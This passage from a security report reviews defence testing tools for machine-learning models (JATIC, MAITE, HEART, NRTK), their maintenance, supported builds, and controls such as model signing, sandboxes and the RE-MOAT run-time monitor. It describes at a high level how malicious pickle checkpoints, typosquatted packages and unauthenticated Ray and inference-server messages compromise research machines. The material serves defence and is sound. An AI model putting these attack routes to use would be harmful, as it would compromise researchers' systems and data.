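The test machine is the weak point in this division. Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026) notes that test engineers have to verify a model's performance without being able to see its internals or training data. Like the hospital team in the earlier example, they may be loading a stranger's checkpoint, and any malicious code in the file would run before the first test began. CDAO also wants testers with no AI expertise to be able to do most of the work themselves, and they are the least likely to recognise a dangerous loading option.

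### Where the tools came from

The briefing lists 11 tools, five of which already existed as open-source software.

| Tool | Developer | Purpose | Already open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | IBM | Attacks on models, and defences | Yes |
| Armory | Two Six Technologies | Large-scale tests of attacks and defences | Yes |
| XAI Toolkit | Kitware | Shows which parts of an image influenced a prediction | Yes |
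| rAI Toolbox | MIT | Alters data to test a model's robustness | Yes |
| Nebari | Quansight | Shared platform for data science | Yes |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit | Kitware | Simulates realistic faults in images | No |
| jatic toolbox | MIT | Common data types and protocols | No |
| Dataset analysis library | ARiA | Measures similarity, drift and complexity | No |
| Terminus | MORSE Corp | Splits data for training and testing | No |
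| RealLabel | MORSE Corp | Finds likely labelling errors | No |
| Gradient | MORSE Corp | Writes test reports in PowerPoint | No |

MIT is the only university on the list, but several of the companies' tools also began as research. Kitware's XAI Toolkit came out of a programme at DARPA, the department's research agency, and its Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) out of research with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. JATIC therefore pays developers to make research code easier to install, combine and use, rather than replacing it with commercial code.

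### Protocols without dependencies

The programme's main technical contribution is a set of shared protocols. Hamilton, Botkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Technologies for Reliable AI Test and Evaluation* that many test tools exist but are difficult to combine. Their team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, was using CDAO funding to build a library to fix this. The library is now called MAITE.

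A protocol here describes what a component must be able to do. MAITE defines five kinds of component: datasets, data loaders, augmentations (which alter the data), models and metrics. A model, for example, must accept a batch of inputs and return a batch of predictions. Any Python object with the right methods qualifies, even if its developer never installed MAITE. One team can then write a tool that alters images and another a tool that scores predictions, and a tester can use both without either team depending on the other's package. CDAO calls such protocols "dependency-free".

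MAITE needs only two other packages, the numerical library NumPy and a small add-on for Python's type system. Its developers kept dependencies few for convenience, but this also improves security, because each dependency is another package that attackers can replace, as they did with one of PyTorch's in 2022. NRTK takes the same approach. Its core needs few packages, and users can add ten optional groups of features. According to NRTK's *v1.0.0*, this makes it possible to install the toolkit on restricted systems with strict rules about dependencies.

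MAITE's protocols do not make a model file safe. While a developer is writing code, a type checker compares the names and types of a component's methods with MAITE's definitions. It can't confirm that the component behaves as described, and it doesn't inspect the file the weights came from, so a model loaded from a malicious pickle file can still satisfy the protocol. MAITE's developers list "safety" among their five design aims, but by this they mean that compatible components should work together as expected. They also want tests to be reproducible for later audits, but acknowledge that there is not yet a central record of how a test was put together.

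### RAVEN

The briefing recommends JATIC's libraries to organisations that already have a commercial machine-learning platform to run them on, such as Databricks or Amazon SageMaker. For organisations without one, it offers RAVEN, a test platform made of open-source parts. RAVEN stores data and models, records experiments, schedules jobs, shares graphics chips among users, and provides dashboards and Jupyter notebooks. Teams can install it in a commercial cloud, in their own data centre, on a supercomputer or on a single machine.

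MetroStar's *Integrating AI into Government Agencies* describes a contractor's work on a JATIC test platform with nearly the same features. MetroStar emphasises that its own platform, which supports this work, uses only free and open-source technology so that customers keep full rights to their data.

These features would help an intruder as well as a tester. Model stores, experiment trackers, notebooks and job schedulers are the kinds of program in which researchers found many of the flaws described in earlier sections. The briefing does not cover how RAVEN authenticates users, who patches its parts or how quickly. A platform that a central team installs from a script could be safer than one that every laboratory sets up by hand, because the team can fix a bad setting once for everyone, but the script could equally copy a bad setting to every laboratory.

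CDAO restricted who could download the tools. In 2024, users needed a military or other government email address, or one from certain government-sponsored research centres, to join the programme's code-sharing site. Several of the libraries are now on public sites too.

### What "hardened" means in HEART

IBM's HEART, one of the JATIC tools, is short for "Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox", a name that suggests security. The original toolbox, ART, lets developers attack their own models and test defences. According to its documentation, ART covers inputs that mislead a model, tampering with training data, copying a model by querying it, and extracting private information. These attacks target the model rather than the computer that runs it.

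HEART's introduction describes it as "operation-ready" and fitted to real Defense Department uses. The listed additions are support for defence testing, compliance with MAITE's protocols, a selection of ART's methods, metadata about the quality of each assessment, guides with examples, and a graphical application for people who write little code. None of these concerns the security of HEART's own code, and the introduction does not mention an audit, restricted loading of model files or a period of security support.

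HEART's *Glossary* defines dozens of terms, including "AI security", and explains the library's full name, but it doesn't explain the word "hardened". *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a web page for a conference talk about HEART, lists two differences from ART, an emphasis on defence needs such as drones and surveillance and agreement with open standards. In HEART's name, then, "hardened" means fit for defence testing, and a buyer would be mistaken to think it means that somebody has secured the code.

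Kitware uses "hardened" in yet another sense in NRTK's release notes, where "API is hardened" means that programmers can rely on the toolkit's commands not to change until the next major version. A few paragraphs later, Kitware uses the word in its usual security sense to describe the restricted systems on which people might install the toolkit.

HEART may still be slightly safer to use than ART alone, because its guides steer testers towards a small set of methods. But the package file for version 0.4.4 is only 33 kilobytes, according to IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)* page on PyPI. Most of the code a tester runs therefore comes from ART and the framework below it, and any flaw in either would remain.

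The same PyPI page lists checksums, which let users confirm that they have the file IBM uploaded. It also records that IBM did not use Trusted Publishing for this version. Trusted Publishing gives a project's build job a short-lived credential for uploads, so the project doesn't have to keep a long-lived token that somebody could steal. Older tokens still work until the project revokes them. Many ordinary packages don't use Trusted Publishing either, but one might expect it of a package written for a defence ministry.

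### JATIC today

JATIC's tools are still in development, though it is unclear how much of the work the department now funds. Kitware announced a second contract, for one year and $2.2 million, in November 2024. It was still developing NRTK in early 2026 and presented it at a naval workshop that March. MAITE's developers released version 0.9.1 on December 18, 2025, according to piwheels' *maite* page.

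Some of the work is also moving beyond the programme. The application *Checkmaite* began as a single place to use all of JATIC's tools. The software company OpenTeams now maintains it with help from volunteers and writes that it "has since expanded focus". CDAO has also moved within the department and is now under the official responsible for research and engineering, according to a timeline on its website.

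NRTK's developers are unusually open about what they have checked. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) lists nine aspects of the toolkit and marks four as verified, including the correctness of its algorithms and its checks on input values. The other five, including realism and independent validation, were in progress in February 2026. The entry for independent validation refers to conference presentations about how well the simulated faults match real ones, and Kitware's own staff gave at least one of the presentations. None of the nine aspects is software security. Input checks can help against attackers, but a department that wanted evidence about security would have to commission it separately.

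### How long do testing tools survive?

A thin extension depends on the project underneath it. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, measured how well developers maintain tools like ART. They started with 11 tools from an earlier comparison, then found 334 more candidates by searching GitHub with 43 terms, such as "adversarial robustness". After reading each candidate's documentation, they rejected 317 of these, many of them course exercises or code for a single paper, which left 28 tools in all.

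A tool counted as active if its main code had changed in the 180 days before January 21, 2026. The five active tools were ART, SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. Another 22 were inactive, and the owner of one more had archived it, which makes it read-only.

The researchers also estimated how long such projects last, based on the 27 tools that nobody had archived. They used a method from medical research that allows for patients who are still alive when a study ends, or in this case, tools that were still active. Half became inactive within about 3.4 years of their first recorded change. The estimated chance of still being active was 92% after one year and 30% after five.

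These figures make the situation look slightly worse than it is. Inactive tools can still work, and the cut-off is strict. Six of the 22 inactive tools had changed in 2025, including TextAttack, a popular tool for testing language models. The study also counts changes to the code rather than flaws, so it can't show that the inactive tools are less secure. But a project without recent changes may have nobody ready to fix reported flaws.

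CleverHans had the most GitHub stars of all the tools, over 6,400, but was inactive, so popularity was a poor guide to whether a tool was active. Company ownership may make a tool a little more likely to be active. In the study's list, two of the seven tools from companies were active, compared with three of the 20 from universities. Those numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, and the percentages in the study's text imply a slightly different split.

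IBM seems to have chosen well when it built HEART on ART, which has 109 contributors and over 13,000 recorded changes, far more than most of the other tools. ART also belongs to a Linux foundation, so its future doesn't depend only on IBM. But closing a reported issue in ART took 173 days on average, while the other four active tools averaged under 52. ART had closed 903 issues, many more than the others, and few of these were probably security reports. A defence office that needs a faster repair would still have to arrange it, because neither popularity nor foundation support guarantees a repair time. HEART and NRTK were not in the sample.

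### Paying for a supported build

Unlike JATIC's tools, a supported build is backed by a company with a contractual duty to supply fixes. The NVIDIA AI Enterprise subscription includes NVIDIA's own tools and its builds of popular open ones. Under NVIDIA's 2025 terms, customers could choose a "production branch" with stable interfaces and monthly fixes for serious flaws over nine months, or a long-term branch that lasted three years. Fixes that change nothing else are very useful on the accredited networks described in the previous section, where each update may need new tests.

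Red Hat similarly sells a tested and supported build of vLLM, AI Inference Server, which it introduced in May 2025. Its production support agreements exclude features labelled "Technology Preview". The newest features, which AI teams often want most, are the most likely to carry that label.

The Defense Department has its own version of this strategy in Iron Bank, a collection of containers it has scanned and approved so that each programme doesn't have to repeat the work. Suppliers must either fix the problems that the scans find or justify leaving them. The process also hardens the containers in the ordinary security sense, by removing unneeded software and tightening settings. However, scanners mostly compare installed versions with lists of known flaws, so they can miss a flaw without a CVE, such as SGLang's unsafe message handling.

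A supported build usually keeps the original design. If vLLM's developers assume a private network between machines, a customer who buys a tested copy still needs one. The supplier may add protection around the software, as Red Hat does for Ray, but the customer has to check whether it did. The customer mainly pays for faster and more predictable fixes to known flaws.

### Building for one purpose

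When Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, its security team explained that the tools administrators use to inspect ordinary cloud servers while they run could also expose users' data. Apple therefore left those tools out of its own servers, which have no remote shell and show staff only a small set of approved measurements. The operating system is a reduced version of the one in Apple's phones and computers. Apple also wrote a new machine-learning stack just to run its own model, so the servers don't need the many features of a general framework.

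Apple records the software for its servers in a public log that it can't secretly change. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running software from that log can read it. Outside researchers can examine the published software for flaws, and Apple offers rewards of up to $1 million for the most serious ones. This is a much stronger check than a checksum on a download page, though users still have to trust Apple's hardware.

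Carmakers need a different kind of assurance. NVIDIA's TensorRT, which prepares trained models to run fast on its chips, has a separate safety runtime for vehicles. Engineers convert the model beforehand, so the car needs only the small program that runs the converted model. The safety runtime supports a restricted set of operations, which leaves less code to test and fewer ways for the program to fail, but some models that work in ordinary TensorRT can't run on it.

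Safety certification mostly addresses accidents. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, deals with malfunctions such as a failing chip or a programming error, while a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks. A certified runtime should cope with faults that its designers foresaw, but the certificate alone is little evidence that it can withstand a malicious model. Bounds checks, fixed memory use and fewer features help against both accidents and attacks.

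Both stacks are practical because their jobs are narrow. Apple's only has to run Apple's own model, and the car's only has to run a model that engineers have already converted. A research group that tries a new design every week could not work within either stack's limits.

### Does separate tooling have fewer flaws?

No one seems to have compared these three kinds of tooling with the public software they replace. Doing so would be even harder than comparing machine-learning software with other software, because outsiders can rarely search a private stack.

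A company's name on the code is weak evidence that the code is secure. NVIDIA has a large security team, yet its NeMo tools ran Python files from strangers without user confirmation, and TensorRT-LLM accepted pickled messages from anyone who could reach it. NVIDIA fixed both flaws. The advantage of a supported product is more in fast, reliable fixes than in an absence of flaws.

Independent audits are better evidence, because the auditor has looked for flaws and can describe what the search covered. The Trail of Bits review of safetensors is a good model, but it was feasible partly because the format is small. An audit of HEART alone would miss most of the code that HEART runs, and an audit that covered all its dependencies would include PyTorch, which has millions of lines of code. An audit also applies to only one version, so an organisation that updates every month would soon be running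 code the auditor never saw.

An organisation that separates its tooling by modifying a copy of public software has to apply each later fix by hand, and the fix may not work with the older code. Even Debian, which does this for thousands of packages, was months late in fixing PyTorch's restricted loading mode. A small defence contractor with a private copy of the same library would probably take longer.

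HEART avoids the problem of a private copy by calling ART as a separate package, so its developers can update ART, but they have to keep up with changes in the software around HEART. MAITE's developers published 21 versions between May 2023 and September 2025. In the release that updated HEART to match one of them, IBM also restructured the core library, all the example notebooks and the graphical application, according to notes reprinted by Safety CLI. Developers of the 28 tools in the maintenance study did similar work. Owotogbe and colleagues found 320 issues and proposed changes that mentioned programming interfaces, and 104 that mentioned features due for removal. Small teams have little time, and compatibility work leaves them less of it for security.

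Removing features is the most dependable way for an organisation choosing among the three strategies to improve security. An intruder can't use a remote shell that a server doesn't have, and a malicious pickle can't compromise a runtime that never unpickles files, whoever wrote the rest of the code. JATIC's small protocols and NRTK's optional packages are modest steps in this direction. Adding RAVEN brings back notebooks, a model store and a job scheduler, which somebody then has to secure.

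## How can research code be run more safely when it cannot be replaced?

Most organisations can't rewrite PyTorch or wait until every open-source tool has a safe design, so they have to put controls around the code they already use. Download checks mainly protect against malicious files. Ray and the inference servers also need protection against malicious messages, which never pass through those checks.

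Every control takes some of the researchers' time, and if one is too slow, people will look for a way around it. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which analysed the Kaggle code, recommends several layers of controls that slow research as little as possible. It also advises organisations to work out which extra controls an experiment needs before it goes into operational use.

### An internal store of approved packages and models

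An organisation can keep copies of approved packages, models and datasets on its own server, and block researchers' machines from downloading them from anywhere else.

An internal store that holds only approved packages blocks attacks that rely on typing mistakes. The NVIDIA team found that Kaggle users had typed "panda" for the pandas library and "mathplotlib" for matplotlib, and attackers publish malware under such misspelt names. A store can also protect against a poisoned update if staff wait before copying new releases. The malicious package that affected PyTorch's test version in December 2022 was a danger for about five days, so a one-week wait would probably have been enough. The same wait would delay security fixes, so staff need a faster route for those.

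An internal store of approved software does little about flaws in that software. Ray and vLLM are popular and come from known developers, so most reviewers would have approved them. A store also slows researchers down whenever they want to try something new. NVIDIA acknowledges this and suggests, as an alternative, a check that runs whenever a program imports a package. An internal store of datasets does, however, make experiments easier to repeat and audit.

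### Checksums and signatures

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the checksum changes too, so an organisation that records it when approving a model can later detect a swapped file without loading it. NVIDIA recommends this kind of check to teams that can't give up pickle. A checksum on a download page is weaker evidence, because an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the checksum next to it.

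A signature ties the checksum to a publisher, who signs it with a secret key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a free tool for signing models. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) describe it as suitable for any file format and model size. According to HiddenLayer, whose staff help lead the project, the tool can sign a whole collection of files. This is useful because attackers can hide code in the small files next to the weights.

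Publishers can sign a model with their own keys, a certificate or Sigstore, according to OpenSSF. Sigstore lets publishers sign without managing a secret key, according to the package page for *model-signing 1.1.1*. It links the signature to an account the publisher logs in to. In an example from Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user enters the identity they expect and the login provider that should confirm it, and the tool checks the model against both.

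The user has to get the signer's identity from a reliable source. If OpenAI had signed its Privacy Filter, checking the fake copy against OpenAI's identity would have produced an error, but checking it against an identity taken from the fake model's page might have shown a valid signature. A model with a valid signature can still be harmful. For example, the ByteDance intern might have been able to sign the malicious checkpoints with a company account.

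Signing takes researchers little time, but it protects them only if publishers sign their models and users check the signatures. Google (2023) planned to build the check into frameworks' save and load commands and to have hubs mark signed models. Built-in checks would probably protect more people than a separate command, which is easy to skip. HiddenLayer writes that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue is already adopting the OpenSSF standard. To record more about each model, Google recommends SLSA, a specification for describing how developers built a piece of software, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out steps towards tamper-proof records about models.

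### Conversion to weights-only files

A team can convert a pickle checkpoint to safetensors on an isolated machine, then delete the original. The publisher's signature won't match the converted file, so the team should check the signature before converting and sign the new file afterward. Conversion doesn't make the settings or Python files that come with a model safe, and it won't reveal tampering with the weights.

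PyTorch's restricted loading mode is a quicker alternative, but it refuses many harmless files. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026), by the team that found the six flaws in Keras and Skops, reports a test of the mode on 334 models from an earlier study of pickle. It stopped all 59 malicious models but also refused 117 of the 275 harmless ones (42.5%). The rate for all shared models is probably lower, since many now use safetensors, but these refusals help explain why researchers turn the restriction off. Converting the refused models in isolation would take longer than turning it off, but is much safer.

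### Loading in a sandbox

A team can examine a new model in a container or virtual machine that can read only that model's files, holds no passwords and has no network connection. A malicious checkpoint can still run code there, but the code has no access to anything worth stealing and can't send anything out. Deleting the container or virtual machine afterwards removes whatever the attacker installed.

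Containers share the core of the host's operating system, so an attacker who knows a flaw in it may be able to escape the container. A virtual machine has its own operating system and is harder to escape, but it takes more work to set up, especially with graphics chips. Some attacks also run only after the model has loaded. The TorchScript attack on PyTorch ran only when the user gave the model an input, so a team that sandboxed only the loading step would have missed it.

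Researchers lose some convenience because they have to copy data in and results out, and errors are harder to find. NVIDIA warns that other organisations may not separate their users as well as Kaggle does, in which case a mistake as small as a misspelt import could affect much more than one experiment.

### Separate networks and authenticated messages

A firewall can put training and inference machines on their own network and allow only listed connections. This stops most outsiders but leaves the machines open to one another, so they also need to check who sent each message. Often each machine has a digital certificate, and two machines verify each other's certificates before they exchange data.

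Some software, such as PyTorch's distributed features, doesn't check who is connecting. Operators can run it unchanged over an encrypted private network that only machines with the right keys can join. An attacker who takes over one of those machines also gets its keys, so the network doesn't replace least privilege. It also doesn't stop attacks through a researcher's own browser, like the one on Ray.

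Encryption can noticeably slow a training run, but it has little effect on a server that answers a few requests a second. Certificates also expire, and a job that runs for weeks may fail if nobody renews them.

### Short-lived credentials

NVIDIA advises researchers to keep passwords and access keys out of their code. Researchers can instead type them in when prompted, store them in environment variables or a secrets manager (a protected store for passwords), or use a service that issues short-lived tokens. Short-lived tokens give the most protection after a leak. If the working credentials in the Kaggle files had each expired after an hour, nearly all would have been useless by the time the NVIDIA team found them. Environment variables are weaker because an intruder on the machine can often read them.

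An intruder can still use a short-lived token until it expires, or request a new one from the same machine. Long training runs need a way to renew their tokens, or the runs may stop overnight.

NVIDIA also recommends scanning code for credentials automatically before the code leaves a researcher's computer. TruffleHog, which NVIDIA used on the Kaggle files, can do this. The scan is one of the easiest controls here, but it finds only the kinds of credentials it has rules for.

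### Monitoring a model while it runs

The scanners on Hugging Face mostly look for known dangerous patterns in a file. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues built RE-MOAT, which instead monitors what the computer does when someone loads or uses the model, without inspecting the file's contents. The method depends on models behaving much more alike than ordinary programs do. Loading one PyTorch model requires nearly the same operations as loading another, so one short allowlist can cover thousands of models.

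A program must send a request to the operating system to open a file, contact another machine or start another program. RE-MOAT intercepts each request and translates it into an action. Reading the model file and reading the computer's password file count as different actions. RE-MOAT then checks the action against an allowlist for that framework and stage, such as loading a Keras model or making predictions with TensorFlow, and logs anything that isn't on the list. Each list has between four and 21 entries. To write the lists, the team ran 600 harmless models it had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and reviewed every new kind of action by hand.

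The team tested RE-MOAT on 31 attack files. Twenty-three used eight CVEs, which were the TorchScript flaw in PyTorch and seven flaws in Keras, four of them described earlier. Four files misused TensorFlow's ordinary functions, and four used a Keras weakness the team had noticed while building the monitor. The attacks stole files, revealed the victim's internet address, planted code or gave the attacker a way to log in. RE-MOAT detected all 31, although it had no rules for any particular flaw and the team had turned off the frameworks' own protections. This is good evidence that it can catch new attacks of this kind.

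The team also collected 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face and analysed the 77,974 that loaded without extra software. RE-MOAT flagged 23, about one in 3,400, and the team confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious, so there were no false alarms. But the team inspected only the flagged files, so it is unknown how many malicious models RE-MOAT missed. The analysis also covered only the loading stage, so it would have missed any attack that started later.

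The 334 models from the earlier study allow a comparison with other tools.

| Tool | Harmless models flagged or refused (of 275) | Malicious models missed (of 59) |
|---|---|---|
| RE-MOAT | 0 | 0 |
| ModelTracer | 1 | 17 |
| ModelScan | 35 | 5 |
| PickleBall | 73 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | 117 | 0 |

RE-MOAT's perfect score depends on how its developers classified 21 of the models. Most of these only print a message, but they do so through a function that could run any code. The earlier study counted all 21 as malicious, while RE-MOAT's developers counted them as harmless because they don't affect the computer. Under the earlier labels, RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious models, or 26%. The new labels make sense for a tool that looks for damage, but some organisations would still want to know that a model contains such code.

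Malware can also detect monitoring and hide its malicious behaviour until the monitoring stops. RE-MOAT has no defence against this, though its developers know of no shared models that do it. In tests on a laptop, monitoring added at most a few seconds per model, and the developers estimate that an experienced analyst could add support for another framework in one or two working days. RE-MOAT is therefore suited to checking models as they enter an organisation, ideally inside a sandbox because it logs attacks but does not stop them. It would need a faster way to intercept requests to monitor a busy inference server.

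### Which controls would have stopped known attacks?

The table applies these controls to four cases from earlier sections. Its entries are based on how each attack works, except for the monitoring of checkpoints, which is based on tests.

| Control | Malicious checkpoint | Hydra settings flaw | Ray's open job interface | ShadowMQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal store | Yes, if reviewers reject the file | Yes, if reviewers check the settings | No | No |
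| Signatures | Stop unknown publishers | Stop unknown publishers | No | No |
| Weights-only files | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sandbox | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage |
| Separate network | Limits damage | Limits damage | Stops outsiders | Stops outsiders |
| Authenticated messages | No | No | Yes, without a stolen token | Yes, without a stolen key |
| Short-lived credentials | Limit damage | Limit damage | Limit damage | Limit damage |
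| Run-time monitoring | Detected in tests | Probably detects it | Unreliable | May detect it |

A laboratory with little time could start with weights-only files and authenticated messages, which together block three of the four attacks. The Hydra flaw is harder to block without changing the code, because the attacker's text can sit in the header of a valid safetensors file. A sandbox would limit the damage, but the reliable fix was a change to NeMo's own code. Monitoring works poorly for Ray because users may submit any command, which leaves no short list of expected actions to check against.

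### Safer defaults and the people who write fixes

When developers make a default safer, they protect everyone who upgrades, including people who have never read a security guide. PyTorch made restricted loading the default, and Ray plans to do the same with tokens. Such changes can break existing programs, but they save thousands of laboratories from each having to build the same protection.

AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to fix them. Anthropic (2026) says it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects by November 2, and that developers had patched 629 of them, about 12%. Many reports were probably recent, so the share may rise. In June, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic wouldn't release details. Anthropic's public list now includes details of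 flaws whose disclosure period has ended, which answers part of that complaint.

Users can still be at risk after a flaw is "patched", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines as the fix having reached the project's own code. SRLabs, a security consultancy, points out that the developers must then publish a release and other projects must adopt it. Keras users were still downloading versions from 2023 long after newer ones came out, so adoption can take years.

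AI can also write fixes. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes a free scanner that sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes. Someone still has to check that each fix works and doesn't break anything else. Research teams are often small, so paying maintainers to do this may now reduce risk more than another scanner would. But paying them won't change a design that developers chose on purpose, as the policies of PyTorch and TensorFlow show.

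### Proving that code is correct

A proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs someone tries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software.

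Anthropic turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical statements. A typical one is that a program will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and a separate program called Rocq checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and the results cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory flaw in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

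It is unclear whether any machine-learning library was among the 123. Proofs of this kind would suit the frameworks' compiled routines, where odd array sizes often cause memory errors. But the October proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, while PyTorch usually runs many threads and does much of its work on graphics chips. Another team's proof, described in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), covers a complete program on x86 processors, which are much more common than RISC-V. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, used AI agents to write and prove models of about 16% of Python's main implementation. This led to 418 bug reports, around 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt memory.

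A proof covers only the code and properties that somebody has described. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a proven version of the compression library zlib and finding a memory flaw in the underlying software, which the proof didn't cover. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that AI can write proofs easily, the hard part is deciding what to prove.

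A machine-learning program can run code from an attacker's pickle file or accept a stranger's Ray job and still exit normally. To prove that a program rules out these attacks, developers would first have to specify which functions a file may call and who may submit a job.
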